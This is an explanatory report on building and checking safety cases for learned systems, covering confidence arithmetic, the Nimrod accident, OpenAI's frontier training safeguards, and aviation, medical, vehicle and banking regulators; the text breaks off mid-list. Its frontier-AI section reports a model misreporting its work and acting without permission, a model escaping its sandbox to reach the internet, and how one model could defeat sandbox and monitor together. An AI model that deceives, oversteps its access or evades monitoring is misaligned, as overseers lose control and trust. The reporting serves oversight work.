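*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common layout with three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Whoever writes the safety case starts from the top claim, which is what the customer cares about, and breaks it into sub-claims small enough for evidence to support directly. The writer also states the context in which the system will work, the assumptions made without proof, and the defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

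Suppose the wheel firm has relabelled its photographs using ultrasonic measurements and trained a new network. The firm's top claim is that the network misses fewer than 1% of wheels with a crack longer than 5 mm. The context for this claim is twelve named depots with their current cameras.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The network finds cracks in new photographs | Testing: it missed none of 299 cracked wheels | Whether those wheels resemble next winter's |
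| Chalk can't change its answer | Proof: for 200 photographs, no change to the patch where inspectors write alters the answer | Other photographs, and marks outside the patch |
| It responds to the crack itself | Reasons: when engineers painted out the crack, the answer changed to "keep" in 96 of 100 photographs | What decided the other four |
| The test was fair | Records: logs and hashes show that the firm ran the test once, on wheels absent from the training data | Whether the ultrasonic labels are right |

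The argument must include the reasons these items are enough. The formula for tests without a failure gives 95% confidence, from 299 wheels, that the miss rate is below 1%. The records give the railway reason to believe that neither reused wheels nor repeated attempts inflated the result. The proof and the painted photographs make it less likely that the network passed by using a clue that could later disappear.

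The top claim could be false even if all four items are correct. For example, the ultrasonic gauge might miss cracks under thick paint. The firm would then have labelled those cracked wheels as sound, so none of them would be among the 299, and the network would have learned to pass them. The firm can investigate this defeater by cutting up some thickly painted wheels and looking for cracks. If it doesn't, the defeater should stay in the case as an open doubt.

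### Why confidence does not add up

Suppose two laboratories test the network on different wheels, and each result has a 95% chance of being good enough to establish the claim. (Treating a confidence level as a probability is a simplification.) If the laboratories' errors are independent, the probability that both results fall short is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the combined confidence is 99.75%.

Now suppose that both laboratories used the same type of gauge, that there is a 90% chance that it detects cracks under paint, and that both tests count for nothing if it doesn't. The combined confidence is then:

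0.90 × 0.9975 ≈ 0.898

That is about 89.8%, lower than the 95% each test seemed to provide alone. Ten more laboratories using the same gauge couldn't raise it above 90%. Examining the gauge would help much more. If it raised the probability that the gauge works to 99%, the total would rise to about 98.8%.

Sub-claims that must all be true combine differently. If the top claim needs all four sub-claims in the table and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81% if they are independent, and can be anywhere from 80% to 95% if they aren't. A shared cause of failure can raise this chance, because the sub-claims then tend to fail together rather than one at a time. So an assessor has to know whether the items back each other up or whether the argument needs every one of them, which can't be learned by counting them.

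### Putting a number on confidence

Several published methods carry out such calculations for a whole case. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give each claim a score for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and the three scores add up to one. After r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
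- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

One example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. A test that found 19 cones and missed one would have nearly the same success rate, but its uncertainty would be 0.091, about a hundred times higher, which the success rate alone would not show.

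The scores change while the system is in use. Engineers attach a safety performance indicator to a claim. The indicator is a measurement with a threshold, such as the share of nearby cones that the network misses in one video frame. Periods without a violation gradually raise belief in the claim, while a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from ordinary statistical updating to get a prompt warning. With ordinary updating, one more miss after 2,440 cones would lower the expected success rate only from 95.62% to 95.58%.

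However, some of the numbers come from judgement. The formula treats the test cones as a fair sample, so Herd and Heinemann add extra uncertainty for doubts about the quality of the data. The test results don't determine how much to add, although the amount may matter far more than the 0.0008 from the formula. They also ran their demonstration in a simulator, which provides the position of every cone. Engineers testing a real car wouldn't have those positions, so they would need another way to find out which cones it had missed.

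In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposals for quantifying confidence. They found that proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. They also constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed validation before anyone used them to help approve a critical system. Such validation would be difficult because someone would have to collect many systems with a score of, say, 99% and count how many later turned out to be unsafe.

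The calculations can still show where a case is weakest, as they did with the gauge, but a regulator shouldn't approve a system because its score has passed 95%.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

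He found that the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 2011 that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports the argument and overlook evidence against it.

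Defenders of safety cases usually reply that someone independent should challenge the argument. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but the review found that QinetiQ supported BAE Systems' work without properly checking it. An independent reviewer therefore needs enough time and access to check the evidence, and enough authority to reject the case.

The other common reply is to write the defeaters into the case, where authors record each doubt, what they did about it, and whether it remains. This makes a known problem harder to ignore, because readers who see "the gauge may miss cracks under paint" with no answer beside it will ask why. It doesn't help with doubts that nobody thought of. Haddon-Cave also suggested calling the documents "risk cases", to keep authors focused on what could go wrong.

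### Safety cases for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that their developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Lee and colleagues give several reasons why this is harder for a frontier model than for an aircraft. Engineers specify what an aircraft should do before they build it, but developers discover many of a frontier model's abilities after training. Many of the model's tasks also have no agreed right answer. Developers therefore often argue that the model is no worse than the system it replaces, even if nobody showed that that system was safe.

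OpenAI turned to safety cases after July 2026, when a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August and used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model reliably acts as its developers intend.

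On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

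The documentation should cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures:

- **Alignment:** Developers repair training tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise tests, with set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning, since training against it can teach a model to hide its intentions.
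- **Containment:** Developers attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run, using checkpoints from frontier training runs. They store the records of what agents did where nobody can alter them.
- **Monitoring:** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call, and can pause the run automatically.

These layers can share a weakness, just as the two laboratories did. Suppose each layer fails to stop one harmful action in ten. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together for one harmful action in a thousand. But a model that is good at breaking into computers might escape its sandbox and disable the monitor by the same means. If one harmful action in fifty defeats all three layers through a shared weakness like this, the combined failure rate is about 2%, twenty times the rate for independent failures.

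OpenAI's procedure also addresses the Nimrod criticism. According to the Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member must look for flaws in the case, assess the risk separately, and write a dissent report. The training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any of them can veto the run.

An internal critic has the same employer as the training team and may share the team's assumptions. The critic may also have too little time to do the job properly. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He argued in October 2026 that the company's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that new rules alone would not be enough. A rushed dissent report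 could be as uninformative as QinetiQ's review.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This seems useful, because attempts should be more common than successes and would give an earlier warning.

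That same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas of internal testing. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

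On this account, OpenAI based its decision on behavioural tests that compared the model with the previous one. In the quoted remarks, Jain doesn't mention a proof, an examination of the model's internals or a completed safety case. The new guidelines would not have covered the decision, because they apply to reinforcement learning and not to deployment, as The Indian Express notes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, so the company may have been judging the model's usefulness as well as its safety.

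Stopping a release is also easier to justify than approving one. One false sub-claim can defeat a safety case, so OpenAI could stop the release without combining its evidence or estimating what the tests had missed. If GPT-6.1 Astra had scored well, the company would have had to ask whether the model behaved better because it recognised the tests.

By November, safety cases were part of OpenAI's process, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During research, when alignment is less certain, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It relies more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gets wider access, so evidence of alignment has to be much stronger by the time of release.

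Some of that evidence will come from outside evaluators. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will test whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can elicit subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions are connected, because a record without attempts means little if the monitors couldn't have detected one.

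### Keeping the argument valid after release

An assurance case describes a particular system in particular conditions, and both can change. Herd and Heinemann distinguish two kinds of safety performance indicator that can show when either has changed. Lagging indicators count bad outcomes, such as accidents, while leading indicators measure early signs of trouble, such as a rise in low-confidence classifications.

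Lagging indicators can be very slow. Suppose the twelve depots photograph 50,000 wheels a month, one wheel in 500 has a crack, and the network misses 1% of the cracks. It then passes about one cracked wheel a month. If the railway uses ultrasound to check 1,000 randomly chosen wheels a month from those the network has passed, it will find a missed crack about once every four years. If the miss rate rises to 20%, the first discovery will take about two and a half months on average, and by then the network will have passed about 50 cracked wheels.

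Drift detection gives an earlier warning by comparing current inputs with the test data. If 8% of the test photographs showed wet wheels and 14% of this month's photographs do, the overall test result no longer describes the current mix. The network may still handle wet wheels well, so the railway should test it on more of them before withdrawing the network. Drift detection can miss a change in something nobody measures, such as a new supplier's steel that cracks in a different pattern.

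Incident data are useful only if investigators can work out what happened. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) used 64 artificial cases to test whether AI agents' records could answer questions about a decision, such as who had the authority to make it. Checking only that a log existed overstated what the records could establish in 75% of cases. The rate for real systems could be quite different, because Solozobov deliberately degraded the records. A company can easily check its own records by trying to reconstruct a few decisions.

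When something changes, the firm has to work out which parts of the case still hold:

| Change | What it voids | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The firm retrains the network | The test, the proof and the check with painted photographs | The labels and the record of where the photographs came from |
| The firm stores the parameters less precisely | The proof, unless it covers the new arithmetic; the firm must also repeat the test and the painted-photograph check | The data records |
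| A depot replaces its cameras | The test result for that depot | The proof, but only for the old photographs |
| Someone finds that the gauge misses cracks under paint | The labels and the test | The proof about chalk |
| The railway inspects wheels by hand half as often | The judgement that missing 1% of cracks is acceptable | All four items of evidence |

The last change is easy to overlook because the network itself stays the same. But the railway relies on the network more heavily, so each missed crack is more dangerous. Before release, a firm can prepare a table like this and decide which checks to repeat after each change, as some medical device makers do when they agree on change plans with their regulator.

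The customer may not know that the model has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which that company can update without notice. The customer can ask for a fixed version, or rerun a set of private tests regularly and investigate any shift in the results.

A fault in one model can also weaken the case for another, because developers use models to generate training data and to grade other models' answers. OpenAI's guidelines therefore call for a way to trace every later use of a misaligned model, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. If a grader turns out to have rewarded deception, for instance, the developer has to reconsider every model it graded.

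In 卜's account, the guidelines also require a plan to pause all affected runs as soon as a new finding might invalidate the safety case. OpenAI had already had to make a similar pause. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access, which disproved the assumption that the sandbox was closed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

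A rise in capability can also invalidate a case, because safeguards that worked for one model may not work for a stronger one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies show that their safeguards are sufficient before a model crosses each set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.

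## How aviation, medical and vehicle regulators verify learned systems

Aircraft equipment in Europe, medical devices in the United States and cars in Europe generally need official approval before sale, whether or not they contain a learned model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines how the developer trained the model. The FDA concentrates on how the finished device performs on patient data, and vehicle authorities concentrate on how the whole car behaves. None of the three requires evidence that training came close to the lowest possible loss.

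### An aircraft that looks out for other aircraft

PilotEye is a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, including gliders and drones that carry no transponder. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, the avionics firm Avidyne applied for approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in December 2021, with EASA validating the work at the same time. The company Daedalean supplied the neural networks. In April 2022, both regulators issued project documents to settle how they would treat technology that existing rules don't cover. At the time, Daedalean expected certification in 2023.

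The process has taken much longer. In June 2025, the aviation news service AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean was still working with both regulators. That October, the American pilots' association AOPA wrote that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation.

Aviation standards grade equipment by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (none). PilotEye's developers are seeking level C. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional development rules up to level C for a few applications, such as recognising runway signs. They add that the standard methods are not enough for levels A and B.

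EASA set out what it expects in Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in March 2024. The document is not binding, but EASA can apply it to individual projects. EASA calls the central part *learning assurance*. Conventional aviation development follows a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* shows how learning assurance turns the V into a W by adding steps for data and training.

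These are the objectives in Issue 2 that bear most directly on training:

| Subject | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| Data | Keep separate training, validation and test sets; in safety-related uses, the test set shares no example with the others |
| Loss | State the loss function and how it relates to the performance measures |
| Starting point | State how training sets the initial parameters |
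| Error | Set acceptable levels of bias and variance, then show that the model meets them |
| Training process | Show that it is reproducible, and analyse its stability |
| Trained model | Test it with noisy inputs, edge cases, adverse conditions, inputs from outside the domain and inputs chosen to mislead it |
| New data | Give a numerical bound on generalisation and check it against the test set |
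| Installation | Show that converting the model for the aircraft's computer has not harmed its properties |
| Service | Confirm that the system cannot learn while in operation |

EASA measures the selected model's "bias" as its average error on the training data, a meaning unrelated to unfairness. Of the three regulators' requirements, this comes closest to a demand about the result of optimisation, but it limits the model's error, not the optimality gap. The applicant proposes the acceptable level. If that level is a loss of 0.50 and training reaches 0.40, the model passes, even if someone could show another model with a loss of 0.31. EASA also asks to see the training curves, but a curve can flatten well above the lowest loss.

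The objectives on reproducibility and stability are more useful because they address underspecification. EASA names random initialisation as one source of instability that applicants may consider, but doesn't say how many times to retrain or how much variation between the retrained models is too much. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers would look very reproducible on ordinary accuracy, but not on pixelated images. To detect underspecification, an applicant should therefore repeat the stress tests, as well as the accuracy tests, on every retrained model.

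### What the agency sees for itself

Most of the objectives begin with "The applicant should". The applicant collects the data, runs the tests and writes the reports, and the agency decides whether the evidence is convincing. It can ask for more, but it doesn't normally train a second model or collect its own test set.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities work out early which evidence they can review directly and which may need an independent assessment. It applies a similar idea to AI tools that approved companies use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is reliable. If a safety-related activity depends on unverified output, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For example, a program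 that searches inspection photographs for corrosion needs less scrutiny if an engineer also examines every photograph.

EASA will not currently approve a system that goes on learning in service. Other failures send the applicant back to an earlier stage, which can be expensive. If poor test results lead the developer to change the data or the training settings, the old test set may no longer count as independent, and the developer may have to collect a new one. This rule is right because a test set can quickly become unreliable when it is reused, but for PilotEye it could mean more flights with other aircraft in view.

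### Objectives that go beyond the methods

The demand for a generalisation bound is the clearest case of a requirement that got ahead of the mathematics. EASA gives a standard formula for the gap between the error on the training data and the error in operation:

gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the largest number of examples that models in the class can label in every possible way.

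Suppose d is 13,000, roughly the number of parameters in one of the ACAS Xu networks. (For a ReLU network, d is often higher than the number of parameters.) With 200,000 training examples and δ at 5%, the formula gives a gap of up to 47 percentage points. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 1.6 billion examples.

EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. It allows applicants to derive a bound from the test results instead, so in practice they meet this objective by ordinary sample testing.

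The second difficulty is showing that the data cover the whole operational domain. EASA suggests counting the examples for each combination of operating conditions, but ten conditions with ten ranges each make ten billion combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes such evidence as a significant engineering hurdle in complex domains. Some things that matter to a camera, such as the cloud behind a white glider it has to find, also have no natural scale. In its concept paper, EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background in an image and that judging completeness will usually take a lot of expert work, case by case.

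EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness, but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations, which cover small regions around particular inputs.

### When every right answer is known

Much stronger evidence is possible for one kind of aviation system. The newest collision-avoidance systems take their advice from a large table, which engineers calculate in advance from a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft. Even after engineers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it was more than 2 gigabytes. Christensen and colleagues compare this with a recent flight management computer that has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store nearly the same advice in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

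The remedy, called a Safety Net, is to run the network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong in a small exception table. In flight, the computer checks the exception table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. If the full table had a million entries and the network got 97% of them right, the exception table would need 30,000 entries. On simplified, open-source versions of the two systems, this method made the horizontal system almost a thousand times smaller and the vertical system more than ten times smaller. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each.

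This design depends little on how well the network was trained. A network that stopped in a bad local minimum would make more mistakes and so need a longer exception table, which takes more storage, but the combined system would still give the right advice for every entry. A regulator would have to check the exhaustive comparison and the exception lookup program, which are conventional software, and could give much less weight to seeds, learning rates and loss curves.

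The guarantee has gaps because Christensen and colleagues checked only the points on a grid, and real aircraft will mostly be between those points. An earlier study used formal verification to cover continuous regions, but only for two fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach, and even that required 304,000 boxes. The full systems' tables are also up to ten thousand times larger than those of the simplified systems.

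More fundamentally, the Safety Net requires a known correct answer for every input. The collision-avoidance table is a complete specification of those answers. PilotEye has no equivalent, because no table lists every possible view of the sky and whether it contains an aircraft. The Safety Net therefore works when a network only compresses known answers, but not for the perception systems that most need new evidence.

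### Rules still in draft

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal to turn the concept papers into regulation. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. According to Unmanned Airspace, a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

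The agency told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems. Developers can still improve a model, but they must retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to go further and considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Applied strictly, that standard would exclude almost any large neural network, including some that might detect a glider before a pilot does.

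The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not issued its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June, the agency released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments on it were due by 12 August.

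The industry standard that would fill in the details is also late. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart, SAE International, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write the standard, called ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and the committee's slides from the same month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due six months later. Applicants therefore still have to negotiate much of the evidence with the regulator project by project, as Avidyne and Daedalean did, which probably explains some of the delay.

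### An eye test without an eye doctor

The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, so it has far more experience with learned systems than EASA. Devices can reach the market by three main routes. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

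IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through the De Novo route in 2018, is a good example of a device supported by strong evidence. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. No doctor would catch its mistakes, so testing it on old photographs would have been weak evidence. The company instead enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where ordinary staff took the photographs, and an independent reading centre graded the patients' eyes using better images.

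Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the results in 2018. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had the disease at the level the device was meant to detect, and it found 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). Both rates were above the targets set before the trial, 85% and 82.5%. But because so few patients had disease at that level, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 82% to 91%, so the trial doesn't establish that the true rate is above 85%.

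As in aviation, the applicant ran the trial. FDA reviewers examine the protocol, data and statistics, and can send questions, put an application on hold or refuse it. They don't usually run the model on their own images. The agency accepts the developer's account of how it trained the model unless something in the file raises doubts.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 calls for more detail about training than the older applications contained, including descriptions of the optimisation method, training settings and loss function, and curves showing how the loss converged. It sets no limit on the final loss. A reviewer can use the curves to spot a run that was still improving when it ended, or a model that fits the training data much better than the validation data, but not to tell whether training missed a better model.

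### How many devices have evidence this good

The evaluation of IDx-DR was unusual. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices cleared between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 126 devices described only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the study began. The summaries for 93 devices did not report evaluation at more than one site.

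A larger study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) by Daniel Windecker and colleagues, covered 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 (56%). Only 41 of those studies were prospective, meaning the researchers planned them before collecting the data, and only 12 were randomised.

*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), by Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, gives a more favourable count, with 148 of 521 devices prospectively validated and 226 lacking any published clinical validation. The two lists of devices overlap heavily, so the teams must have classified the studies differently. Together, the counts suggest that the share with prospective evidence is between a twentieth and a little over a quarter.

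These counts come from public summaries, and companies may have given the FDA more than the summaries mention. Not every device needs a trial, either. For example, software that measures lung volume on a scan can be checked well enough against old scans with known measurements. The lack of multi-site evidence is harder to excuse, since testing on old records from a second hospital is cheap. Even testing at a second hospital would not be enough, because Epic built its sepsis model on data from three health systems and the model still did poorly in Michigan.

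### Approving a change before anyone makes it

Retraining changes a device's model, and a significant change to a device ordinarily needs a new submission to the FDA. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA another option, the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

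The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, divides a change plan into three parts. The first lists the specific modifications, such as retraining the model to work with a second type of retinal camera. The second sets out the protocol for making them, including the new data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and how the update reaches users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. A change that the plan doesn't cover, or that fails the plan's tests, is subject to the ordinary rules.

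The FDA can't approve a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet, so it approves the test that the checkpoint will have to pass. This is a sensible response to underspecification, but it makes assurance depend on the test. Suppose a company retrains every three months for three years, each new version is slightly worse than the required standard, and each test has a 5% chance of passing such a version. The chance that at least one of the twelve passes is 46%, even if the company uses fresh data every time. A Bonferroni correction would bring this below 5% by limiting each test's chance of passing a substandard version to 0.4%, but it would require more test cases.

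### A car that drives in traffic

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways while the driver does something else. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approved it in December 2021 for speeds of up to 60 km/h under UN Regulation No. 157. Countries negotiated the regulation through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and later extended it to speeds of up to 130 km/h and to lane changes.

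The applicant submits a description of the system and its operational domain, a hazard analysis, and the measures that address each hazard. The approval authority, or a testing organisation it designates, audits this material and the company's safety management, much like reviewing a safety case. Some confidential documents can stay with the manufacturer if the authority can inspect them there.

Unlike EASA and the FDA, the vehicle authority also commissions its own tests of the product. Testers check on a track that the car stays in its lane, stops for an obstacle, follows a car that brakes and copes with one that cuts in. They also drive it on public roads. The authority relies on the manufacturer for simulations and most of the mileage, because track tests can cover only a few situations.

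The regulation turns "drive safely" into something that a tester can measure. When a slower car cuts in, for example, the automated car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is more than:

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second. The first term converts the stopping distance at a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared into a time, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a reaction. If the automated car is 10 metres per second faster, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the other car cuts in closer than that, this clause doesn't require the automated car to avoid the collision. The rule also requires that the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

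The rule applies to distances and speeds, which a tester can measure with separate instruments, rather than to the perception network's output. It therefore doesn't require a definition of a car in terms of pixels, which nobody can give. But passing at 10 metres per second with a clean grey hatchback on a dry track is weak evidence of how the system will handle a dirty trailer in low sun, and the regulation contains no method for extending one result to the other. The manufacturer has to argue in its safety documentation that the result applies to other conditions.

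After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars and report critical incidents to the authority, and a recorder in each car stores when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over. This monitoring is a strength compared with a one-off approval, but it is slow to produce evidence about rare events, for the reasons Kalra and Paddock gave.

Driverless vehicles face additional rules. Under a German law of 2021, the KBA approves the vehicle, the authority responsible under state law approves the area where it will operate, and a human supervisor must be able to switch it off remotely. An EU regulation of 2022 on fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative acceptance criterion of one death in ten million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence from driving alone that its vehicles meet this criterion, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a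 death. At 25 miles per hour, this is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo has driven without a human driver. A manufacturer that adopts the criterion therefore has to rely mainly on simulation and argument.

UNECE's vehicle forum planned to vote in June 2026 on an automated driving regulation that would apply beyond motorways. The proposal combines a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests and in-service reporting. In the United States, by contrast, federal law does not require approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator investigates and orders recalls afterwards.

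### The same model with another seed

If each of the three companies retrained its approved network with a different random seed and changed nothing else, its new network would score the same on average but might fail in conditions the old one handled well.

In aviation, this would be a controlled change, and the company would have to verify the new checkpoint. EASA would already have asked about reproducibility, so the original file might give some indication of how different the new model could be. In medicine, if an approved change plan covered the update, the company would run the agreed tests and release it. Without such a plan, the company would have to decide whether the change was significant enough for a new submission. In a car, the manufacturer would have to assess whether the new software affected anything the authority had approved and, if so, apply for an extension. UN Regulation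 No. 156 governs that process.

Aviation, medical and vehicle regulators all treat the checkpoint as the thing they approve, which is right. Only aviation regulators also ask what other models the training procedure might have produced, and they let the applicant decide how thoroughly to answer.

The rules don't require proof that a model is optimal, but this is probably not a serious gap. Proof that IDx-DR had the lowest possible loss would not have shown the FDA how many patients it would miss, and in the Safety Net, a proven lowest loss would only have saved memory. For most deep networks, nobody could provide such a proof anyway.

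Requiring applicants to measure the spread between retrained models would be easier and more informative. The networks in PilotEye or a retinal camera are small enough to train ten times, and the applicant already has the stress tests. EASA could add a number of seeds and a maximum spread to an existing objective. The FDA could ask for the spread in change control plans, where the company already plans to retrain the model.

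## How financial supervisors and general AI laws verify models

A bank can usually start using a new credit model without outside approval. Its own staff have to test the model and challenge its developers, and the supervisor examines how well they did so. The European Union's AI Act divides the work similarly for most of the systems it calls high-risk, including credit-scoring systems.

### Validation inside a bank

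American banks built their model validation methods around *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The guidance's main principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who have an incentive to find faults, the skill to find them and the influence to get the model changed. Under the guidance, validators should generally be people who neither developed the model nor use it, and who have no stake in whether it passes. Validation has three core elements: evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

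Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If a bank's model gives 10,000 loans an average 3% chance of default within a year, the bank should expect about 300 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 35, so 360 defaults would point to a fault in the model. But a recession affects many borrowers at once, so the validators have to work out whether the model or the economy explains the difference. The full comparison also takes a year, so the agencies want banks to add early-warning measures.

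The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so these data will remain incomplete however long it waits.

Ongoing monitoring checks that the model's input data are still accurate, that nobody has changed the code without approval, and that customers and markets still resemble those the model was built for. It also counts overrides, which are cases where staff reject the model's answer. If overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

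Conceptual soundness is the hardest element to apply to a learned model. The 2011 guidance calls for a documented theory and logic, generally supported by published research and sound industry practice. A traditional scorecard can meet this requirement because its developers choose perhaps a dozen factors, and a lender can defend the direction of each one's effect, such as a lower score for someone who has used most of their card limit. For a neural network or a collection of several hundred decision trees, a training program produces the formula, and no published theory explains why it should have that form.

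Validators can still ask useful questions about such a model:

- Does each input belong in a credit decision, or does it stand in for something else?
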